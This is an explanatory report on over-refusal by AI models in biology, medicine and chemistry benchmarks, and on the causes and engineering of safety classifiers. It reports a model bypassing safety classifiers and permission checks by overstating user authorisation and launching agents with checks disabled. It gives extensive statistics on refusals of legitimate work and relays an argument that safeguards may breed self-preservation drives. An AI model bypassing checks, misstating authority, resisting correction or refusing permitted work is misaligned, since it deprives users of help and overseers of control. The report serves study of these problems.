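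If Vaughan is right that suspicious vocabulary accumulates over a session, refusal rates measured on short requests will be too low for the later steps of a long task. Anthropic weighted the training examples for its cyber classifiers towards long agent tasks because it considers them the route to widespread abuse. It is unknown whether this also made the classifiers more likely to flag long legitimate tasks.

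A refusal disrupts an agent's work more than a person's. A programmer who is wrongly blocked can read the notice and type the one-line fix herself, but an agent often works unattended. If it stops at step 300 of 500, the programmer may come back in the morning to a database already converted to a new format and a website that still expects the old one. She then has to work out what the agent changed before she can continue or undo it. Falling back to a weaker model avoids the stoppage, but that model has to continue a plan that it might not have chosen or be able to carry out.

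An agent may also try to get past the block. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. But a false positive can lead an agent to bypass a safeguard just to finish legitimate work, and an agent that gets past a mistaken block might also get past a correct one.

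## Biology, medicine and chemistry

Three benchmarks from 2026 measured how often AI models refuse harmless biology requests, with widely different results. In BioTIER, most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. In BioSecBench-Refusal, the strictest system refused 74% of routine research tasks. Some of the gap comes from differences between models, but the same model can also refuse about 2% of harmless requests in one test and 58% in another. Medicine and chemistry have fewer and weaker tests.

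### How often models refuse harmless biology

BioTIER gives the most reassuring figures. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions by hand, and each question passed three rounds of expert review. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers on them between April and June 2026. Most models scored high on the 144 harmless questions, and nearly all the exceptions were Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.7%. Anthropic's other heavily safeguarded models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%. SecureBio calls over-refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode" for most general-access models.

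As SecureBio notes, most of the errors were in borderline subjects, such as laboratory safety rules, the evolution of pathogens and the history of biological weapons programmes. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused (in at least seven runs out of ten) 23 of the 60 questions on these subjects (38%) and 10 of the 84 on ordinary biology (12%). For Opus 4.7 the figures were 35% and 8%. A student who got no answer to one ordinary question in ten would still find the model unreliable. Protein engineering was one of the worst ordinary subjects, with Sonnet 4.6 usually refusing three of its six questions.

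RefusalBench consists mostly of protein design prompts, and models refused them much more often. A typical low-risk prompt asks how to design a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs target. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026. Across all 141 prompts, including those about dangerous targets, the share a model declined or deflected ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

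On the 47 low-risk prompts alone, the models refused 20% on average, but rates differed sharply between them. Kimi K2.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than half, and three other Claude models refused about a third. The remaining thirteen models refused 6% or less.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* tests AI agents on whole jobs. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks, most of which require the agent to open and analyse files such as a protein structure or a set of DNA sequences. The 16 combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the 61 routine tasks, and Anthropic's Opus models refused most often. About a tenth of all runs produced no usable result, and the researchers counted these as not blocked, so the true refusal rates may be slightly higher. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary by LatchBio, one of the two companies behind the test, co-author Patrick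 Boyle describes his "daily experience" of using leading AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration."

Several models took part in both BioTIER and RefusalBench, which makes the disagreement easier to see.

| Model | Refused in BioTIER (harmless questions) | Refused in RefusalBench (low-risk prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
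| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 2% or less | 91.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% to 5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% or less | 3.8% |

GPT-5.5 also refused 44% of the routine tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, though a biologist who read only the BioTIER result would expect it to refuse hardly any.

### Why the results disagree

One reason is that the requests differ in size. BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. RefusalBench prompts call for a step-by-step design method, and an agent in *BioSecBench-Refusal* has to do the work itself, which gives a filter many more chances to block it.

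Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that BioTIER's harmless questions are also shorter and less practical on average than its dangerous ones. A safeguard that simply blocked long, practical biology questions would therefore score fairly well, though it would be useless in a laboratory. BioTIER is thus a better guide to a student's experience than to a working virologist's.

The tests also score refusals of dual-use questions differently. BioTIER gives models credit for refusing its 149 dual-use questions, while *BioSecBench-Refusal* counts a refusal of similar work as a refusal of legitimate research. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 33 of BioTIER's 144 harmless questions, or 23%, and 146 of its 149 dual-use questions. For a verified scientist who should get answers to both kinds, the same replies would give an over-refusal rate of 61% (179 of 293).

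In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, most of GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks came from OpenAI's filter rather than the model itself, so someone using the model without the filter could see far fewer refusals.

Access may also explain why Kimi K2.6's results in the table are so inconsistent. It refused 91.5% of the low-risk prompts in RefusalBench, but in BioTIER it answered almost every harmless question and refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous ones. A model that refuses questions about a human protein would be expected to refuse more questions about pathogens. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, so several companies can host it and add their own filters. Weidener and colleagues used intermediary services for the models of every company except Anthropic, and they counted a block by such a service as a refusal. A host's filter may therefore account for some of Kimi's refusals, although this is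 only a guess. Leaving Kimi out would hardly change the range of results, because Opus 4.7 refused 90.9% of all the prompts.

Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, five to seven weeks after the first runs, with the same questions and grading. Results changed less for harmless questions than for dangerous ones.

| Model | Dangerous and dual-use questions refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
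|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Google appears to have put a filter in front of Gemini. In May, none of the model's refusals came from such a filter, and by July almost all of them did. SecureBio says it saw these changes during the three months it spent finishing the test and writing the paper. But on the harmless questions, none of the four models' refusal rates changed by more than about two percentage points. Different test dates also cannot explain the results for GPT-5.5, because it refused hardly any of BioTIER's harmless questions and most of RefusalBench's low-risk prompts in the same month.

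All three tests are now out of date in another way, because none includes Anthropic's Fable models, which have had a separate and much broader biology classifier since June. Developers have begun to run BioTIER on newer models themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports that Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous and dual-use questions, the second-highest rate of 13 models. More than a dozen of the models that Marshall and colleagues tested in the spring had higher refusal rates, so Beam's rank is hard to interpret without knowing which models it was compared with.

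### What sets off a refusal

The other 46 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* test whether agents notice danger in fictional requests that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard in the attached data. In one, a user asks for help producing a protein, and the agent can tell that it is toxic only by inspecting the sequence file. Each system refused between 1% and 62% of these tasks, and nearly all systems refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

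This result makes sense because the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks are full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". Any filter that relies mainly on the text would block the routine tasks and allow the hazardous ones. The comparison is good evidence that current filters work this way, but it is a poor estimate of how many real hazards they miss, since real wrongdoers may not hide their aims so carefully.

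The refusal rates for the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 systems. *BioSecBench-Refusal* attributes this to a single trigger, the surface text. But the same correlation would appear if some companies blocked more biology of every kind, whatever their filters reacted to. The 16 systems also contain only ten different models, from four companies.

The gap between refusals of routine tasks and refusals of hazardous ones widened from biosafety level 1 to level 3, on the four-level scale for how strictly a laboratory must contain an organism. This is consistent with a filter that reacts to the names of dangerous organisms, which appear openly in routine tasks.

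In a second version of the test, agents only had to judge whether to accept each task, not carry it out. The researchers hoped that reasoning about the biology would reveal hazards that the filters had missed, and to some extent it did. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were given the request directly. But with one kind of agent software, GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20% of all the routine tasks, up from 4% when it was doing the work. OpenAI's filter blocked another 40%. Asking the model to look for danger seems to have added more false alarms than correct rejections, although the filters let so few tasks through that these figures are preliminary.

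In RefusalBench, the best predictor of a refusal was the company behind the model. Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, after allowing for task type and risk level. Odds are the ratio of refusals to other replies, so the refusal rates differed by a smaller factor. Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of the low-risk prompts, compared with 12.9% for the others, and 93.1% of the medium-risk prompts, compared with 16.5%.

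The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on four Anthropic models and fourteen others. Accounting for this gives a plausible range of about 6 to 78. A company's home country did not predict refusals, but the test included only one European model.

Almost all of Anthropic's refusals (2,218 of 2,223) carried the same reason, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that standard blocks stopped the prompts somewhere before they reached the model, rather than the model weighing each case, so they describe the effect as a property of Anthropic's service as a whole. Refusal rates can also differ widely between models from the same company. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the low-risk prompts, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4.3%.

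Refusal rates also varied by the kind of task, even when the target was an ordinary human protein. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of low-risk requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of low-risk requests to design an enzyme. They refused every low-risk request to make a protein more stable, but the test has only three such prompts.

Before the test, Weidener and colleagues ranked the eight types of task by how directly someone could use the result. Refusals mostly rose with that ranking. Their published rates give a rank correlation of about 0.88, lower than the 0.976 the paper reports, because three types in the middle came out in reverse order. The prompts name no pathogens, so a filter that looked only for pathogen names could not produce this pattern. Other words, such as those that describe design work, could still have triggered the refusals, and the researchers did not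 test this with reworded prompts.

### More refusals without better judgement

Grok 4.20 had the best discrimination in RefusalBench but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. It refused 81.7% of the high-risk prompts and 3.0% of the low-risk ones, which gives a Youden's J of 0.787. Kimi K2.6 refused twice as many prompts overall, but its J was only 0.038 because it refused nearly everything.

Within Anthropic's Opus line, discrimination fell sharply with version 4.7:

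| Version | Low-risk prompts refused | High-risk prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
| Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |

Opus 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them were low-risk. It did not become more lenient on any prompt. Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression, and for an honest researcher it was. But the older versions already refused every high-risk prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on those. A stricter safeguard might also stop more disguised requests, which RefusalBench does not include.

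Partial answers were common on the high-risk prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the time, but it gave full answers just 16.2% of the time and partial answers 64.3% of the time. Half of the 18 leading models showed some version of this behaviour. Nobody graded the content of the partial answers, so some may have left out exactly the details that should be withheld, while others may have included all the dangerous information with a disclaimer.

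In BioTIER, Gemini's refusals of dangerous and dual-use questions rose by 28 percentage points between May and July, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. SecureBio concludes that a model can become safer without refusing harmless science questions more often.

That conclusion holds for a model starting from 45.5%, but the tradeoff remained among the models at the top of the scale. Eight models refused more than 90% of the dangerous and dual-use questions, and each of them also refused at least a tenth of the harmless ones. No other model refused more than 5% of the harmless ones. All eight came from Anthropic, so the cause may be how one company decides what to refuse rather than a limit that every company would hit. The refusal rate on harmless questions also varied among the eight. Opus 4.8 refused 1.5 percentage points fewer of the dangerous questions than Sonnet 4.6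 but answered at least ten points more of the harmless ones.

### Medicine

Many of the "harmless" prompts in the largest medical test do not resemble anything a doctor or patient would ask, which is a more fundamental problem. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) tested 30 models on health prompts in seven categories, including drug abuse, self-harm and medical misinformation.

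The researchers built the prompts in much the same way as OR-Bench's. They collected 2,306 harmful health prompts from existing tests, and Kimi K2, a model with few safety restrictions, rewrote them into 39,886 that should be harmless. Seven safety classifiers then voted on each one, and the 31,920 prompts that at least four approved went into the final set.

The main results cover the 1,000 hardest prompts. Refusal rates on these ranged from 0.1% for two of Alibaba's Qwen models to 81.1% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Models from different companies also differed in which subjects they refused.

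| Model | All hard prompts refused | Biological and chemical harm | Mental abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 83.5% | 61.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 60.8% | 25.6% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% | 83.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 20.7% | 61.8% |
| Meditron-7B (a medical model) | 6.9% | 4.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These refusal rates are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often they refuse questions in practice. A prompt counted as hard only if at least ten of the same 30 models had refused it, which guarantees an average refusal rate of at least 33% on the hard prompts. The actual average was 42%. The results therefore don't imply that GPT-5 would refuse two thirds of the questions hospital staff ask.

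Zhang and colleagues also measured how often five of the models gave a useful reply, which they call the safe-completion rate. Another model, Grok-4, judged whether each reply contained a full answer, a partial answer, only safety advice or nothing of value. Full and partial answers counted as safe completions.

Models that rarely refuse can still fail to give useful answers. Qwen-Max refused almost nothing and had a high safe-completion rate, with useful replies to about 70% of the prompts, but the remaining 30% or so got replies that neither refused nor helped. Meditron-7B had one of the lowest refusal rates in the test, at 6.9%, but its safe-completion rate was below 10%, so more than four fifths of its replies were neither refusals nor useful answers.

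GPT-5's results on the two measures seem to contradict each other. It refused 66.8% of prompts, so it can have usefully answered at most a third of them unless some replies count as both, yet Zhang and colleagues describe its safe-completion rate as high. The likely explanation is that they detected refusals by searching for keywords. A reply that begins with "I can't help with that" and then gives sound general advice would count as a refusal in the first measure and a useful partial answer in the second. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write roughly this kind of reply. If this explanation is right, the 66.8% includes many replies that a user would have found at least partly helpful.

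The relation also depended on the prompt. When Grok-4 classified a prompt as one that could serve both good and bad purposes, Qwen-Max and Gemini 3 Pro tended to answer, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tended to refuse.

Some of the prompts also probably did not deserve an answer. Grok-4 rated the intention behind some of the hard prompts as malicious, though the test counts them all as harmless. One of them asks, in very odd language, for a scheme to make the colours in skin images support an "illusory" story about pigment cells. Fifteen models refused, and a careful dermatologist might also refuse, since it sounds like a request to fake evidence. Human checking of the data was limited to sorting 196 of the original harmful prompts into categories.

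These prompts do not resemble the work of the hospital pharmacist asking about a dose. Fable 5's refusals of standard disease cases and anatomy questions are closer to real medicine, but they come from a single model with unusually broad safeguards. There is little data on how often current models refuse ordinary questions from doctors, nurses and pharmacists.

### Chemistry and controlled drugs

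Few tests measure over-refusal in chemistry. Most measure whether models refuse enough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used two sets of harmful chemistry questions and treated a higher refusal rate as safer. It praised a small Llama model for refusing 92.7% of the questions in one set. This scoring is reasonable for harmful questions, but a model that refused every chemistry question would have scored even higher. SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER to chemistry.

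The earliest evidence on controlled drugs is limited. Weidener and colleagues cite a 2025 test that put questions about controlled substances to four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of them, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all. Companies treated the subject differently, but the results don't establish how many of Claude's refusals were mistakes, because questions about such substances are often dual-use.

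In a newer test, *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked eleven models how to make 282 substances. Fifty are clearly harmless, and the others range from banned sports drugs to chemical weapons. The researchers work for a company that is automating chemistry laboratories, so they have an interest, as customers, in models that answer.

They report how often each model cleanly refused to help with the harmless substances, and how often a reply gave some of the chemistry before the model refused or the provider's safeguard cut it off. The clean refusal rate excludes these interrupted replies, but they also leave a chemist without a complete answer, so the two figures together give a better idea of what a user would experience. At the lowest reasoning setting, for example, Fable 5's replies broke off in 32% of cases and the model cleanly refused in 26% of the rest, which leaves about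 50% of all cases without a complete answer.

| Model and reasoning setting | Cleanly refused | Interrupted | No complete answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta), high | 96% | 14% | About 97% |
| Claude Fable 5, low | 26% | 32% | About 50% |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 39% | 5% | About 42% |
| GPT-5.5, low | 3% | 21% | About 23% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 7% | 11% | About 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 6% | 0% | About 6% |
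| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By the combined figure, Fable 5 left fewer requests about harmless substances unanswered at the high reasoning setting. Its clean refusals increased as it reasoned for longer, but far fewer replies broke off halfway. GPT-5.5 had almost no clean refusals but failed to complete roughly one harmless request in five.

Some of the models that refused no requests for harmless substances refused hardly anything else either, most clearly DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is more impressive because, at the high setting, it cleanly refused 63% of the requests for controlled or dangerous substances and none for harmless ones. GPT-5.5 refused 85% of the dangerous requests and Fable 5 refused 94%, but both also refused some harmless ones. With only fifty harmless substances in the test, the exact rates may not carry over to a working chemist's requests, but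 the differences between models are too large to be explained by which substances were chosen.

Fable 5 also refused questions that involved no synthesis. In another part of the test, Wang and colleagues asked 800 questions about the properties of molecules, such as their weight or number of rings. A correct ring count seems unlikely to do harm, but Fable 5 refused 38 of the 800 questions at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest. Most of the refusals concerned biologics, a group of medicines that includes many proteins. At the highest setting, its accuracy on biologics was 60% if refusals counted as wrong, and 95% if Opus 5 answered in its place.

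In *SafeMol*, a small study of specialised chemistry models, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that safety training can move over-refusal from one kind of request to another. They trained the model Omni-Mol to refuse harmful requests, and tested it with and without a diagram-like representation of the molecule. They measured refusals of legitimate questions about hazardous molecules separately from refusals of ordinary chemistry tasks.

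After safety training, the model refused 1% of legitimate questions about hazardous molecules, down from 2–5%, but it also refused 10.7–15.6% of ordinary tasks, which it had never refused before. The same training affected a second model, ReactXT, more severely, raising its refusals of ordinary tasks from less than 1% to more than a third. The researchers suggest that ReactXT suffered more because it specialises in a single task. They describe over-refusal after the training as largely low, which is fair for questions about hazardous molecules but not for everyday chemistry work with either model.

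## Why safety measures catch harmless requests

Omni-Mol, one of the chemistry models in *SafeMol*, began refusing ordinary tasks only after researchers trained it to refuse harmful ones, so these refusals were a side effect of that training. Researchers and companies have offered several explanations for such side effects, and each requires a different fix. Some concern what a model learns from examples, while others concern how a company weighs the model's errors or how little information a filter has about a conversation.

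### Learning refusal from examples

Safety tuning teaches models to refuse mostly through examples, which work best when the text itself shows whether a request is harmful, as it does with killing a Python process and killing a person. If a hospital administrator and an attacker use the same words, a training set that covered both would pair one text with two correct responses, and the model would have to consistently give one of them or vary at random. A model can learn to recognize a user's purpose only when the text contains evidence of it, but it can always learn from a request's resemblance to harmful text.

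The best evidence that models rely on resemblance comes from the competition prompts of Campbell and colleagues, where a prompt's overall meaning predicted refusals far better than a list of attack words did. Adding the researchers' own labels, such as task type and claimed authorisation, only raised the AUC from 0.827 to 0.842, but a small gain was to be expected because the text already contained some of that information. The researchers describe a "harm-adjacent" region of meaning that the models had learned to avoid, but don't establish what defines it. It might be closeness to the harmful examples in the training data, but testing that would require the data.

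If resemblance is the problem, adding harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones should help. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found this when they built safety classifiers at Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). They wrote rules for both permitted and forbidden content, and call the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal. On chemical weapons, for example, the permitted list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted ones.

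Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, and the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If the update released only harmless requests, as intended, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks involved harmless requests. Better examples can't explain the whole drop, because Anthropic also chose to narrow its safety margin.

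Models sometimes refuse even when they discuss a good reason to help, so a request's resemblance to a harmful one does not explain every needless refusal. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), Pattison, Manuali, Lazar and colleagues asked 18 model configurations to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Evaluations of Model Judgment and Safety* (2026), the models refused in 75.4% of 19,430 responses, and 56.5% of those refusals discussed the reason the rule lacked authority. In about 43% of all responses, therefore, the model discussed the user's best argument and still refused.

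The cases were synthetic and concerned rules, not code or laboratory work. Even so, a model that can discuss why a request is justified may still refuse it, and better comprehension alone would not fix that. Making models more willing to help also has a drawback. Grok-4 helped more often than the GPT-5.4 models, which helped in only about 8% to 11% of cases, but it also helped with a third of the control requests.

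### How unequal penalties move the boundary

Even a model that estimates risk perfectly will refuse many honest users if its training penalises harmful help much more than needless refusal. In training by reward, the pressure builds up in four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to a training request. Some help and others refuse.
2. A grader scores them. Helping with a harmful request costs H points, and refusing a harmless one costs R points.
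3. Training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. It changes the same parameters for all similar requests, so requests the model cannot tell apart end up with the same treatment.
4. For each such group, the model drifts towards whichever response scores better on average.

Suppose a share *p* of the requests in a group is harmful. Answering all of them costs *p*H points per request on average, and refusing all of them costs (1 − *p*)R. Refusing therefore scores better when

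***p* > R / (R + H)**

| Penalty for harmful help, compared with needless refusal | Refusing scores better when harmful requests exceed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |
| 999 times as large | 0.1% |

With the penalty at 99 times, the scoring rewards a model for refusing a group in which 98 of 100 people are honest. A company may want this where one answer could contribute to a catastrophe. It becomes a problem when the same penalty also applies to questions that standard textbooks answer.

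A model learns when to refuse from the share of harmful requests in its training data, which can be far from the share among users. Developers need plenty of harmful examples, so they may include as many questions about persistence from attackers as from defenders. If training penalizes answering an attacker 9 times as heavily as refusing a defender, refusing is the better choice only when attackers make up more than 10% of askers. If only one real asker in 1,000 is an attacker, the model should answer everyone, but it learns to refuse because attackers ask half the questions in its training data.

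This arithmetic shows the direction of the pressure but not its size, which depends on penalties that only the developers know. It also leaves out partial answers, a third option besides helping and refusing. The same rule does apply to a separate classifier, whose threshold the company sets directly.

### Why a stated purpose counts for little

Users can state the purpose missing from a request, but they can easily lie about it. In the student competition, requests that claimed authorisation were even refused more often. Campbell and colleagues suggest this may be because jailbreak attempts make the same claim.

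How much a claim of authorisation should matter depends on how often attackers and honest users make it. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask about persistence is an attacker, and that 20% of attackers claim authorisation but only 5% of honest users do. Among a million people who ask, 200 attackers and 49,950 honest users make the claim. About one in 250 people who make it is an attacker, which is four times the overall rate, but the rest are honest.

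Whether a refusal is justified at 0.4% depends on the penalties. If harmful help counts 99 times as much as a needless refusal, the threshold for refusing is 1% and the model should answer. If it counts 499 times as much, the threshold is 0.2%, so the claim turns a request the model should answer into one it should refuse. If attackers and honest users make the claim equally often, it should not affect the decision.

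A model has to estimate these frequencies from its training data, which may contain many jailbreaks and few honest professionals explaining their jobs. Sharma and colleagues rephrased both harmful and harmless examples in many ways, which should teach a classifier that the framing of a request reveals little. But they also added machine-written jailbreak attempts, and if some framings occur mainly in those, the classifier could learn to treat such framings as suspicious. This is only an inference from the method, since the researchers did not test how their classifiers respond to honest statements of purpose.

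Some people do lie to these systems. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. Anthropic writes in its account of the biology safeguards that sophisticated wrongdoers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state laboratory can describe a research project as plausibly as a university can.

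That is a good reason to give an unsupported claim no weight when the answer would greatly help an attacker and a mistake could kill many people. It is a much weaker reason to hold the claim against the person making it, and it does not justify ignoring the claim when the answer would add little to what an attacker already has.

A claim also deserves more weight the harder it is to fake. Anyone can type "I'm on the blue team", but passing an identity check is harder. A system prompt falls in between, since the users of a hospital's chatbot can't edit it, but anyone with a developer account can write one. Campbell and colleagues warn that a defensive agent's system prompt will often include a statement that the agent is authorised to analyse threats, and that this statement could itself increase refusals, though they did not test this. If they are right, refusals would be a bigger problem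 for the agent than for a student, because the agent may have nobody to rephrase the request.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Stronger defenses against jailbreaks tend to block more harmless requests. An attacker can try many versions of a harmful request and needs only one to get through. Some of these versions resemble ordinary questions, so a company that tries to block them will also block some harmless questions. Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers shows how severe this conflict can be and how much engineering improvements can reduce it.

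Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after their "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. A language model writes thousands of example requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these. It also adds harmless requests from contractors to the training data to reduce false positives.

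Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that researchers built to withstand people paid to break it. They gave little weight to convenience, and the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The paper concedes that such a system might be safer but impractical to deploy.

An improved version with the same kind of rules refused about 1.74% of requests, after the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and varied the training examples more. It also stopped more attacks in a test on a sample of the earlier attempts, although the attackers had not targeted the new version, which made its test easier than the prototype's. A company that had seen only the prototype might have concluded that safety required refusing nearly half of all requests.

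For a third version, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues set limits on over-refusal in advance. They then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The limits included at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on longer exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most five extra points on OR-Bench. When they later enlarged the classifier or its training data, it generally caught more attacks at the same false positive rate.

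On Claude.ai, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. It blocked over 95% of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model's own training alone. But wrongful refusals were much more common than average for expert chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of these, and 1.5% of easier chemistry questions.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, describes three changes. First, a single classifier judged each answer together with its question, which more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers but increased computation by 50%. To reduce the computation, the team put a lighter classifier in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the heavier one. Finally, they replaced the lighter classifier with a probe like the one in Fable 5's security check,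 which adds almost no computation because it reuses the main model's own calculations.

The two-stage design reduces false positives because the second stage checks the requests that the first one flags before any are refused. If the first stage flags 2% of a million harmless requests, or 20,000, and the second blocks 2.5% of those, only 500 requests (0.05%) are refused. But the second stage doesn't check harmful requests that the first one misses, so the first stage has to be oversensitive.

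In a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the real system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic estimates its computing cost at about 1%.

| Version | What it guarded against | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% | High |
| Improved version, same kind of rules | The same | About 1.74% | Lower than the prototype |
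| Improved version, narrower rules (2025) | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without it | 23.7% |
| Next generation (2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% of harmless requests | About 1% |

Anthropic describes the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% reduction, which is more precise than the data allow. The earlier 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant. The two figures also come from different models and different traffic. The fall from 44% to well under 1% is too large for these problems to explain, but the size of the latest drop is uncertain. The rate for chemists may also be much higher than the new average, as it was with the old one.

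More precise classifiers did not lead to fewer refusals when Fable 5 launched five months later. Anthropic explains that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. A better classifier lets a company refuse fewer requests at the same level of protection, but the company can instead use the improvement to release a more dangerous model.

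### What a filter has to go on

The first generation of constitutional classifiers used one classifier that received only the user's input and another that received only the model's output. An administrator might explain that a program keeps returning after restarts and ask how to remove it. Any useful answer would have to describe how the program survives restarts, but the output classifier would receive that description without her question, which shows that she wants to remove the program.

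The output classifier also estimated after each token whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped as soon as one estimate crossed the threshold. A later sentence on removing the program could not undo the block. An answer that explained the attack before the removal was therefore more likely to be blocked than the same answer in the opposite order.

Judging the question and answer together removes part of this problem. Anthropic tested the change mainly against attacks, so its best figure, a halving of successful attacks, does not measure false positives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the next generation, compares several designs after adjusting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A design that catches more attacks at that rate could often be readjusted to refuse fewer harmless requests while still stopping as many attacks as the earlier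 design.

The probe has even more context because the main model's internal activity reflects the conversation so far. In the same tests, the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so when one wrongly flags a request, the other is more likely to classify it correctly.

Additional context can make a mistaken refusal more likely. For example, a server log uploaded by an administrator can make her innocent question look more suspicious. The main model could reply with a question about what she has already tried, but a filter has to allow or block the request using only the information it already has.

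### Campos on misuse training and misbehaviour

Siméon Campos, who had pushed for stronger protection against misuse, now thinks such protection may do worse damage than blocking honest users. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, posted on 22 November 2026 under the name simeon_c, Campos argues that it can make models misaligned, meaning they act against what their users or developers want.

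Campos argues that no human has to withstand manipulation as persistent and sophisticated as models face, and that a person who could would need to be close to paranoid. Campos concludes that training a model to resist it leaves "local traumas", which make the model hostile and irrational near a forbidden subject. The model may also develop drives such as self-preservation, which are useful for almost any goal. Campos suspects, with less confidence, that filters alone could produce such drives, because a block can end the agent's run.

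The post is based on one briefly mentioned incident. Campos's cofounder ran into misaligned behaviour and heard "a functional equivalent" of "Sorry Davidad, I'm afraid I can't do that". The line adapts what the computer HAL says in *2001: A Space Odyssey* when it refuses to let an astronaut back into his ship. Two days later, Campos concluded that the safeguards had directly caused the behaviour.

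This incident may deserve attention because it shows that the behaviour is possible, but a single case cannot show how often it occurs. It also cannot establish the cause, because nobody knows what the same model would have done on the same task with weaker safeguards, or on an equally frustrating task about something harmless. Talk of trauma suggests an inner state that no one has measured, and it is unnecessary to the claim that training makes the model behave worse near forbidden subjects.

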